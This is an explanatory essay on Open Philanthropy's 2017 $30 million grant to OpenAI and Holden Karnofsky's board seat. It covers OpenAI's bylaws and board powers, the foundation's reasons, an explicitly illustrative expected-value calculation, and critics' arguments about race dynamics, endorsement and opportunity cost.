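# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

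## The grant, the two organizations and the record

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation in San Francisco, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director, whom the foundation did not name. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) made clear that it valued the seat more than the money. It expected general funding to do some good, but it made the grant mainly for the partnership and the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

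"Safety" here mostly means alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. "Governance" is vaguer, but it seems to have meant public policy at least as much as how OpenAI itself was run, since Karnofsky planned to press for, among other things, close analysis of the policy problems that AI might raise.

The money was general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything it did, including making AI more capable. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader grant in response. Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal.

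### The two organizations in early 2017

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Its staff looked for causes where money might do an unusual amount of good and recommended grants for them. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures also lists the OpenAI grant in its own records, on the same terms. The grantmaker was called the Open Philanthropy Project in 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

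In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that the two of them govern a new AI laboratory with Moskovitz, Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Altman was running the startup investor Y Combinator at the time. OpenAI launched without that group. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that came out during a later lawsuit, includes the exchange between Altman and Musk.

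OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding team. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. It reported $1 billion in commitments from its backers and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

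OpenAI was a small laboratory with nothing to sell. Brockman later put the staff at about 40 at the beginning of 2017, and Sutskever counted 55 that July. Its staff published research, trained programs to play the video game Dota 2 and worked on a robot hand. According to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, OpenAI took in $13.8 million in 2016 and spent $11.2 million. One annual payment from Open Philanthropy was therefore nearly as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2016, although spending rose to $28.7 million in 2017.

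### What the board could do, and what one director could do

OpenAI's rules determined how much power a board seat carried. They are in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general that includes the 2015 certificate of incorporation and the January 2016 bylaws.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation ruled out capital stock, committed its property to charitable purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its income or assets. The board of directors ran the organization, directly or through people who answered to it. Each year the directors elected a president, who was also the chief executive, and they could remove that person with or without cause, subject to any employment contract.

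Larger changes went to a vote of the "members". These included a sale of substantially all the assets, a dissolution, a change to the certificate or bylaws and, where Delaware law required a vote, a merger. OpenAI's members were its directors, rather than a wide body of supporters as in some nonprofits, so the directors voted on these changes and also elected and removed directors. Donating did not give anyone a vote.

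Each director had one vote. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could then carry a motion. On a board of five, for instance, a meeting needed three directors, and two of those three could decide. (OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 lists five people as directors: Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky, Musk and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark. They may not all have served at the same time.)

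A director could do little alone. Karnofsky was entitled to notice of meetings, a vote, and access to OpenAI's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to his role as a director. The board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing. If he refused, the board then had to meet to act, and the other directors could outvote him. He could not call a special meeting by himself, since that took the president or two directors, and he could not dismiss anyone by himself.

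The bylaws also gave Karnofsky little security in the seat. Directors stood for election every year, and the members could remove one at any time without giving a reason. A majority of all the members could do this by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The bylaws reserved no seat for a funder, and Open Philanthropy's page about the grant mentions no right to choose Karnofsky's successor. A separate agreement could have added such a right, but neither document refers to one.

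OpenAI's board could delegate most of its authority to a committee of one or more directors. If it had done this for safety, Karnofsky and his fellow overseer could have made binding decisions in that area without the rest of the board. Open Philanthropy did not specify whether "oversee" meant having this kind of authority. Without such a committee, they could oversee safety only by attending meetings, asking questions and persuading others.

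In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Such a clause would have mattered a good deal to a director tasked with safety, but the bylaws the board adopted in January 2016 do not contain one.

These were the rules when Karnofsky joined the board. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so the directors had presumably amended the bylaws by then. A single director's powers may also have changed in later years.

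### Timeline

- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announced the grant and the board seat. Karnofsky appears as a director in OpenAI's tax filing for that year, but not on the registration form that reached the attorney general on 28 August. Either the form was out of date or he took his seat some months after the announcement.
- 20 February 2018: OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure from the board, which left Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. The paperwork was less tidy. On 25 March an adviser, Shivon Zilis, reminded Musk that he was still technically a director and should send a resignation effective 20 February. The tax filing gives 21 February.
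- 11 March 2019: OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in which investors' returns had a ceiling and the nonprofit's board kept control. Karnofsky was still on that board.
- 2021: Karnofsky left. The tax filings list him for 2021 and not for 2022, which fixes the year but not the day. On 8 September OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, was joining the board.
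- 17 November 2023: The board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, under pressure from investors and employees, as Fortune (2024) recounted, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.
- October 2025: OpenAI completed a restructuring of its for-profit business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit continues as the OpenAI Foundation.
- April and May 2026: Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory went to trial. He lost on 18 May.
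- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, joined the nonprofit's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation describes that second role as a non-voting observer's.

### The evidence and Musk v. Altman

The best evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted is its own page about the grant. The page dates from 2017, so hindsight about OpenAI could not have shaped it. But it is a public statement about a new partner, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote it. Open Philanthropy also wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

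People who were involved have described what happened afterwards in interviews and forum comments. Their accounts can include things that no public document covers, but most of them spoke years later, when they already had a record to defend or regretted a decision. Tax filings and corporate documents help establish dates and formal powers, but they don't show what anyone argued in a meeting.

The remaining material comes from Musk v. Altman. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. By the time of the trial, in federal court in Oakland, he was claiming breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He sought damages, which KTVU's *Live updates*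 put at about $150 billion, and asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that the statute of limitations barred both of his main claims, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported, so they did not decide the claim against Microsoft. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

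The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so no court has settled whose account of OpenAI's early years is right. The case produced a large body of private messages and sworn testimony. The messages are valuable because their writers did not expect the public to read them, but the lawyers picked them to fight over Musk's donations and Altman's honesty, and Open Philanthropy's grant was a side matter. OpenAI has also published emails on its own site to support its side of the dispute.

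Some of the information about Karnofsky in the messages passed through several people. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, Zilis sent Musk a summary of Karnofsky's reaction to the idea, based on what Altman had told her. The summary is useful evidence of what Altman was telling people that month, but weaker evidence of what Karnofsky had said.

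## Why Open Philanthropy made the grant

### How the deal came about

Moskovitz's name came up in plans for OpenAI almost two years before the grant. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That June, he proposed five governors, including Moskovitz. Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the governors would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The emails, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, don't show whether anyone had asked Moskovitz.

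Altman's plans for OpenAI included outside overseers. In October 2015 he suggested a "Safety Board" that would begin with himself and Musk and might add three more people within a year, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). It would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. A month later he planned a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. Karnofsky's eventual role looks a lot like what Altman proposed, though that doesn't prove the proposals led to it.

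OpenAI first asked about a grant for safety research, which would have paid for specific work that Open Philanthropy could have checked. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support and a partnership, giving up control over how OpenAI spent the money in return for a role in OpenAI's governance. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked with its leaders, and consulted technical advisers, safety groups and other AI laboratories.

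In a later forum comment, Moskovitz recalled Altman's attitude as closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not" than to selling a board seat to close a deal. He added that young companies normally give seats to their major investors. He had gone back to messages from 2016 before writing the comment, so the two sides were probably talking by then. His account fits Open Philanthropy's if Altman issued a general invitation and the foundation worked out the terms, but neither account establishes who first suggested the seat. Moskovitz's account does suggest that OpenAI granted the seat fairly easily. If so, the seat alone is weak evidence of how much influence OpenAI expected to hand over.

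### The case for getting close to a laboratory

Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority in 2016 because of what it called transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave more concrete definitions. One was a system that could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a change. Another was a set of systems that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016.

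In a second post for Open Philanthropy that May, Karnofsky described two main dangers. Authoritarian governments or terrorists might misuse the technology, or a very capable system might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was especially likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But he warned that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might not take enough.

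Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it wanted to become closely involved with one of the few industry laboratories that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought such laboratories would probably be essential to how these dangers played out, and more so if industry gained ground on universities as AI progressed.

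OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, fit best. Open Philanthropy based this judgment largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and had personal ties to Karnofsky that the foundation disclosed. A third candidate, Vicarious, published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident, although Moskovitz has written that he served on Vicarious's board. Open Philanthropy said it chose OpenAI over DeepMind because of shared values, existing friendships and the San Francisco location it shared with OpenAI. Google's ownership of DeepMind must also have made OpenAI easier for a charitable funder to join, though Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason.

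Open Philanthropy then had to explain what closeness would accomplish. It expected three effects:

- Researchers inside a leading laboratory would find it easier to work on safety. More of them could build a career on it.
- Other AI researchers would take the subject more seriously if a leading laboratory did. In 2016 Karnofsky had complained that the people working on AI risk overlapped very little with mainstream machine-learning researchers, and that the field gave its members little incentive to think about the problem.
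- If transformative AI seemed to be getting close, the laboratory would help shape the policy debate, and Open Philanthropy would already have a relationship with it.

Open Philanthropy also expected the arrangement to help it understand AI research better, get to know top researchers, and choose its other grants more wisely. It could say that its case for the grant depended on the partnership because none of these benefits would come from OpenAI having more money to spend.

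The grant was a change from Karnofsky's plans. His 2016 list of likely grants included existing safety groups, academic centers, policy analysis and fellowships. The list left room for other opportunities but didn't include general funding for a frontier AI lab. He mentioned OpenAI mainly as the place where Musk was putting his time and money.

The early steps of the argument look right in hindsight. A few companies did come to dominate AI development, and OpenAI was one of them, which was far from obvious when it had a few dozen employees. The claim that a close relationship would bring influence was much less well supported. Open Philanthropy listed possible benefits of a partnership, but it didn't explain how one would change OpenAI's behavior if safety conflicted with something OpenAI's leaders badly wanted.

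Open Philanthropy may not have expected that to happen often, since it described those leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Karnofsky had written in 2016 that philanthropists who help young fields grow must often back groups for their leadership and mission, before there are results to judge. Open Philanthropy did this with OpenAI. As evidence of the alignment, it said that OpenAI's leaders cared about AI's effects on society and worried about its risks. They did, but the private emails also show a competitive motive. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as two places where safety work might become established, but Musk, at least, saw them as rivals. Karnofsky had expected precautions to suffer if leading laboratories competed with each other.

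### The disagreement over openness

The foundation reported one difference with OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, its founders stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Musk's draft of the announcement called this the organization's "underlying philosophy", and Altman's draft kept the idea.

Brockman explained the reasoning in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at Wired. He argued that if many agents have roughly equal abilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. On this view, the danger is that a single company or person will control the most powerful system.

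*Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, made the opposing argument. Open Philanthropy listed the essay among its sources for the grant, and Sutskever summarized the argument for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain point (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then OpenAI publishing everything would let an unscrupulous group with enough computing power skip the safety work and reach that point first. Nobody else would then have time to act as a check.

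Open Philanthropy thought broad distribution of AI might reduce risk or might increase it, for example if laboratories needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 it believed OpenAI had moved toward this view. It cited more recent public material from OpenAI and wrote that it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It still thought that it and OpenAI had different starting assumptions and said further disagreements wouldn't surprise it.

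The emails suggest that Open Philanthropy read OpenAI correctly on this point. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a message that, according to The Verge, came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It called open-sourcing AI "actually very dangerous" and linked to the Slate Star Codex essay. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that not sharing the science would be fine. He said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI has since published Sutskever's remarks as part of its dispute with Musk, and Internal Tech Emails has published the exchange as a document from the trial. Brockman made a milder version of the same point to Wired, saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology.

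OpenAI's shift away from openness was real, and it began more than a year before the grant, so it is very unlikely to have been invented to please Open Philanthropy. But an organization can become less open for safety or for competitive reasons, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Agreeing that OpenAI might one day keep its research private also didn't mean agreeing on how fast it should go or whose money it should take.

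Open Philanthropy counted its remaining differences with OpenAI in the grant's favor. If the two sides shared values but started from different assumptions, and both were unsure, each could learn from the other. That reasoning is reasonable for a research partnership but works less well for oversight, where a director may need to get a result as well as a good discussion.

### Why $30 million

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. By comparison, in October 2017 it awarded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading safety group, $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017).

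The grant partly reflected the foundation's general approach, which it called hits-based giving. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, knowing that many such grants would achieve little. It also had more money than its staff could spend well. In 2016 Karnofsky had described senior staff time as scarcer than funding and complained that few grants in AI safety were ready to make. The foundation could therefore part with a large sum more easily than the amount suggests, and it may have found it harder to spare Karnofsky's time for weekly visits to OpenAI.

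Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter much more if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky had called 20 years "urgent" by a philanthropist's standards, because funders often need decades to build up a field. An early arrival also strengthened the case for OpenAI in particular, because a laboratory that leads today has a decent chance of still leading in ten or fifteen years but may be forgotten in 80. Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that, if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

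The foundation also doubted that anyone could plan well more than ten years ahead. A grant for a particular line of safety research is useful only if that research fits the systems people eventually build. A close relationship with a leading laboratory might be useful in many futures, because the funder could respond to events as they happened. This is a good argument for flexibility, but if the world is that hard to predict ten years ahead, so are OpenAI's finances, its leaders and Open Philanthropy's standing with them.

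Finally, Open Philanthropy usually avoided supplying too much of any one group's budget, and OpenAI had other donors. In early 2016 Musk had agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million from others, according to the trial exhibits that The Verge catalogued. Added to those pledges, Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have been a little over a fifth of the total. Actual donations were lower, which made Open Philanthropy a more important donor than the pledges implied. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 shows about $33 million in revenue, and one annual payment was equal to about 30% of that.

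### An illustrative calculation

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was working within an expected-value framework, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. The foundation didn't publish such a calculation for OpenAI. A simple one shows how the argument works and where it is fragile. It multiplies three numbers:

1. The chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years.
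2. The chance that OpenAI is extraordinarily important if it does.
3. The amount by which the partnership lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that case.

Open Philanthropy published a figure only for the first, the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky put it at 10% or more, which Open Philanthropy later restated as at least 10% by 2036. He was only moderately sure of that number but highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. An expert survey supported his view, but he thought the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were also close friends, and he acknowledged the risk of relying on them too heavily.

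The other two numbers are made up. The second is 50%, a rough reading of "fairly likely". The third assumes that the partnership lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying the three gives 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or a 1 in 20,000 chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe. Dividing $30 million by that chance shows that the grant is worth more than it costs if preventing the catastrophe is worth more than $600 billion. World economic output was around $80 trillion a year at the time, so preventing a global catastrophe would easily be worth more than that.

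The table changes one input at a time.

| Illustrative case | Transformative AI within 20 years | OpenAI extraordinarily important | Change in catastrophe risk | Break-even value of preventing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | 0.1 points lower | $600 billion |
| Karnofsky's more cautious minimum | 1% | 50% | 0.1 points lower | $6 trillion |
| OpenAI probably not central | 10% | 10% | 0.1 points lower | $3 trillion |
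| Very little influence | 10% | 50% | 0.001 points lower | $60 trillion |
| Partnership does net harm | 10% | 50% | 0.1 points higher | None |

The inputs are multiplied together, so moving from Karnofsky's 10% to his more cautious 1% weakens the case tenfold. The third input, the effect of one director and a friendly relationship, matters most because nobody knew even roughly what it was. A skeptic and an optimist could easily differ a thousandfold about its size, and they could also disagree about whether it was good or bad.

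The third number combines three guesses: the chance that Open Philanthropy's influence lasts until OpenAI builds something dangerous, the chance that OpenAI is then heading for a catastrophic mistake, and the chance that the influence is enough to prevent it. If these are 20%, 5% and 10%, their product is the one in a thousand used above. The first guess is the most troubling, because the grant lasted three years and the argument concerned the next twenty. A director could still have made a difference long after leaving, through the people OpenAI hired or the habits it formed. Otherwise, the influence had to outlast both the grant and Karnofsky's time on the board in some other way.

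The last row shows a problem with betting on a small chance of a very large impact. When the stakes are this high, a slight harm matters as much as a slight benefit. If the grant raised the risk of catastrophe even a little, for example by hastening dangerous systems, the expected loss would be far more than $30 million. Karnofsky's 2016 list of risks and reservations covered alarmist media coverage, premature regulation, wasted effort and the danger of an echo chamber, but not speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy didn't weigh that possibility in its published case for the OpenAI grant either.

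This calculation leaves out what Open Philanthropy hoped to learn, which would make the grant look better. It also leaves out what else $30 million could have funded, and with stakes this high, almost any grant that helps slightly will seem worth making. To justify this one, Open Philanthropy needed to believe that influence at OpenAI would do more good than its other options. It did believe this, and said that close involvement with such a laboratory was likely one of the most effective ways to increase work on AI risk, but it didn't publish a comparison.

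### Karnofsky's planned role and the tests for the grant

Much depended on what Karnofsky would do once he joined the board. His weekly visits to OpenAI, for all-hands and other meetings, would total about 150 over three years. Few outside directors spend that much time at an organization. It would have let him hear about problems early and get to know the researchers, which was probably a better source of influence than his one vote.

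Two of the three things he expected to advocate for were alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", and intensive analysis of the policy problems that future AI might cause. These correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of risk that Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI, described in the 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*: whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and how influential actors will respond as AI advances.

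Karnofsky's third aim, high-quality basic research, wasn't specific to safety, since basic research can make AI more capable as easily as it can make it safer. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups focused on AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

The public plan, which was preliminary and modest, was to encourage good work and make introductions. Karnofsky didn't announce any plan to seek limits on what OpenAI built, a say over what it released, or a commitment to remain a nonprofit, though he may have raised these in private.

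Open Philanthropy also wrote down how it would judge the results. It set three questions for following up on the grant:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups, in its talent and its chances of making progress toward transformative AI?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues of AI risk?

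Open Philanthropy set two tests for renewing the grant after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI move toward becoming a positive force for safety. The foundation joined the tests with "and/or", so passing either one might be enough.

Publishing these tests in advance was useful, and few funders do it, but the tests were easy to pass. Open Philanthropy could answer the first question favorably by pointing to what it had learned, even if OpenAI hadn't changed at all. The faster OpenAI advanced, the better it would score on the second question, even if it was advancing carelessly. The grant could meet the second renewal test even if OpenAI was doing harm overall, as long as Karnofsky was making it somewhat better. That is a defensible reason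 for a director to stay on a board, but a weaker reason to give the organization more money.

The tests also required Open Philanthropy to judge its own influence, which is hard to do fairly. If OpenAI hired more safety researchers, Open Philanthropy would have to decide whether Karnofsky was the reason. OpenAI's 2016 tax return already listed building a safety team among the year's accomplishments, so some of that growth would have happened without him. Open Philanthropy set no threshold for failure, didn't record what it expected OpenAI to do without a grant, and didn't promise to publish its reviews.

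## The case that the grant was a mistake

People began criticizing the grant within weeks. The usual complaint is that Open Philanthropy helped OpenAI and OpenAI turned out badly, but that runs together four separate claims:

- The money sped up a capabilities race, in which laboratories compete to build more powerful AI first.
- The grant endorsed OpenAI, which helped it recruit people and win trust.
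- The same $30 million would have done more good somewhere else.
- Nobody has had to answer for the decision.

Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, made versions of all four in the spring of 2017. He took the danger from advanced AI seriously, as did most of the people who disagreed with him in the comments.

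### A rival for DeepMind

Hoffman set out the race argument in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He thought that before OpenAI, DeepMind was far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it seemed close to building something dangerous. A close competitor leaves less room to pause. Each laboratory trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip some safety work to get there first. This matters most in a hard takeoff, when nobody would have time to correct a mistake. Publishing results, as OpenAI planned to, would bring in still more competitors.

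Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's and DeepMind's research had little to do with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do a different kind of harm, by drawing money, attention and talent away from groups that worked on the long-term problem. He seems to have favored the wrong scenario, since the kind of research both labs were doing did lead to today's most powerful systems. This makes his argument about a race look stronger now than he judged it to be.

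Several commenters rejected the idea of a two-sided race. One pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed. Another, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because governments and scientists in Asia noticed when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

Christiano, who worked at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, accepted that coordination usually gets harder as the number of laboratories grows. He thought Hoffman overstated the effect, and that one more laboratory might even help if its intentions were good enough. Christiano doubted that the general harm of extra competitors was reason enough for Musk to leave AI to Google and DeepMind if Musk believed they were likely to do something destructive. He thought the real dispute was over whether OpenAI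 would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. That is probably the question that matters most, and Open Philanthropy was relying on its own judgment of OpenAI's leaders to answer it.

This exchange was about whether OpenAI should exist. It already existed by March 2017, so a critic of the grant must also show that the $30 million made OpenAI move faster than it otherwise would have. Moskovitz disputed this in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero, and thought it would most likely have raised its next round sooner.

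In a 2023 forum debate, a critic argued that even a 0.001% contribution to the AI race could make the grant harmful overall. A defender replied that speeding up the race by 0.001% would be well worth it if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A third person thought the grant had sped up the race by far more than 0.001%. All of these figures were guesses, and small changes to them reverse the conclusion about whether the grant did more harm than good.

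### What OpenAI gained from the deal

Hoffman's more original argument was about the price. Some people had called the board seat a bargain. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued the opposite:

1. OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion, so $30 million was only about 3% of what it would eventually have.
2. A laboratory that rich would not give up a board seat for so little money.
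3. OpenAI must therefore have been getting something else.
4. The obvious candidate was validation. By becoming a donor, Open Philanthropy vouched for OpenAI as a safety organization.

On this view, a low price for a board seat is a bad sign, because the buyer makes up the difference by lending its reputation. Hoffman thought the grant still had to be large by Open Philanthropy's standards, because a grant of the usual size would have made OpenAI look like just another applicant. He explained this in the comments on the copy of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* at LessWrong, a forum where many people discussed AI risk.

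The first step of the argument is the weak one. The $1 billion was a pledge, and a commenter said at the time that OpenAI might have far less than that in the bank. The tax filings support the commenter, since Open Philanthropy's yearly payment was a large part of OpenAI's income, which gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to want the money.

Hoffman answered that if the money was significant, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that he believed made AI more dangerous, and if it wasn't, Open Philanthropy was lending OpenAI its reputation. That is a fair challenge, but it's hard to argue both halves strongly at once. The more OpenAI needed the money, the less reason there is to think it was seeking Open Philanthropy's reputation, though it may have wanted both. Moskovitz remembers Altman as relaxed, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't desperate for cash and slightly supports Hoffman's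 argument.

A blogger called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone connected to both organizations, asked why OpenAI would need anyone's approval. It had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted. The blogger also made up three innocent explanations to show that the known facts allowed them:

- OpenAI would have given Karnofsky a seat for free, but charging for it made it easier to refuse other groups.
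- Open Philanthropy was paying for a particular project and had good reasons to keep it secret.
- Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI, and no other group could absorb that much.

Hoffman thought the first was mostly true and compatible with his own account. He set aside the second because anyone can claim to have secret plans. The third contradicted Open Philanthropy's statement that it made the grant mainly for the partnership.

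Aceso Under Glass also objected that Hoffman had no evidence for treating support for one group as an implied snub to the others. That objection seems right about motives, since Hoffman had no direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders set out to buy approval. But a grant can act as an endorsement even if nobody intends it to, and Open Philanthropy knew this. In August 2016 it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy later explained that it had kept the grant small partly because a large one might signal a stronger endorsement than it intended.

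Seven months after its grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI 60 times as much. It had published its doubts about MIRI, but on its page about OpenAI it praised the laboratory's leaders and reported no clear disagreements. Readers would almost certainly have taken this as an endorsement.

It is harder to establish whether the endorsement changed what anyone did. One commenter told Hoffman that nobody seemed to be citing the grant as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about people new to the subject a year later, who would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as a recommendation. If MIRI and similar groups took money from the same funder and said little about OpenAI's problems, these newcomers would see a consensus.

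Stephen Fowler, who reopened the argument over the grant in 2024, thought Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there, based on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards. He also thought the grant had helped OpenAI present its products as safer than they were, though he was unsure how much that had mattered.

A defender of the grant conceded much of this point in 2023. They guessed that effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. The effect of $30 million would be tiny by comparison. The defender didn't think the grant was the reason most of them were there, and still rated it as quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. The guess is very rough, but if it is even close, Open Philanthropy's endorsement could matter more than the money even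 if it influenced only a handful of careers. However, Amodei and Christiano were working at OpenAI before the grant, so safety researchers had other reasons to go there.

In a comment on Hoffman's race post, Sarah Constantin worried that the grant would also endorse one kind of safety research. Christiano worked on "prosaic" AI, meaning systems built with methods much like those of existing machine learning. Constantin considered this the easier problem and expected people to mistake it for the whole problem, especially since it let them keep a conventional career. Christiano answered that MIRI's researchers thought his approach was impossible, not too easy, and that people should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying behind a very hard one. The most capable systems since then have come from machine learning, so his focus was sensible. Constantin doubted whether such methods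 would work in much stronger systems, and that question is still open.

### What else $30 million could have bought

Hoffman correctly said that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted a list of the foundation's grants that August. It has eight grants under AI risk up to March 2017 besides OpenAI's, and they total $9.76 million, about a third of the OpenAI grant. Adding the two later AI grants on the list and MIRI's renewal in October brings the total to only $17.4 million.

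The largest of the eight went to the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016* describes it as a five-year grant, so the center received about $1.1 million a year, compared with $10 million a year for OpenAI.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Size of the OpenAI grant by comparison |
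|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 times larger |
| MIRI (renewal) | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 8 times larger |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,994,000 | 15 times larger |
| MIRI (first grant) | August 2016 | $500,000 | 60 times larger |

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the gap came from differences in pay. OpenAI had to compete for machine-learning researchers, who were paid very highly, while MIRI mostly needed mathematicians, who cost less. Hoffman replied that Open Philanthropy had said it wasn't trying to scale up OpenAI. He asked why, if money wasn't scarce and AI risk was so important, it didn't give MIRI as much as MIRI could use.

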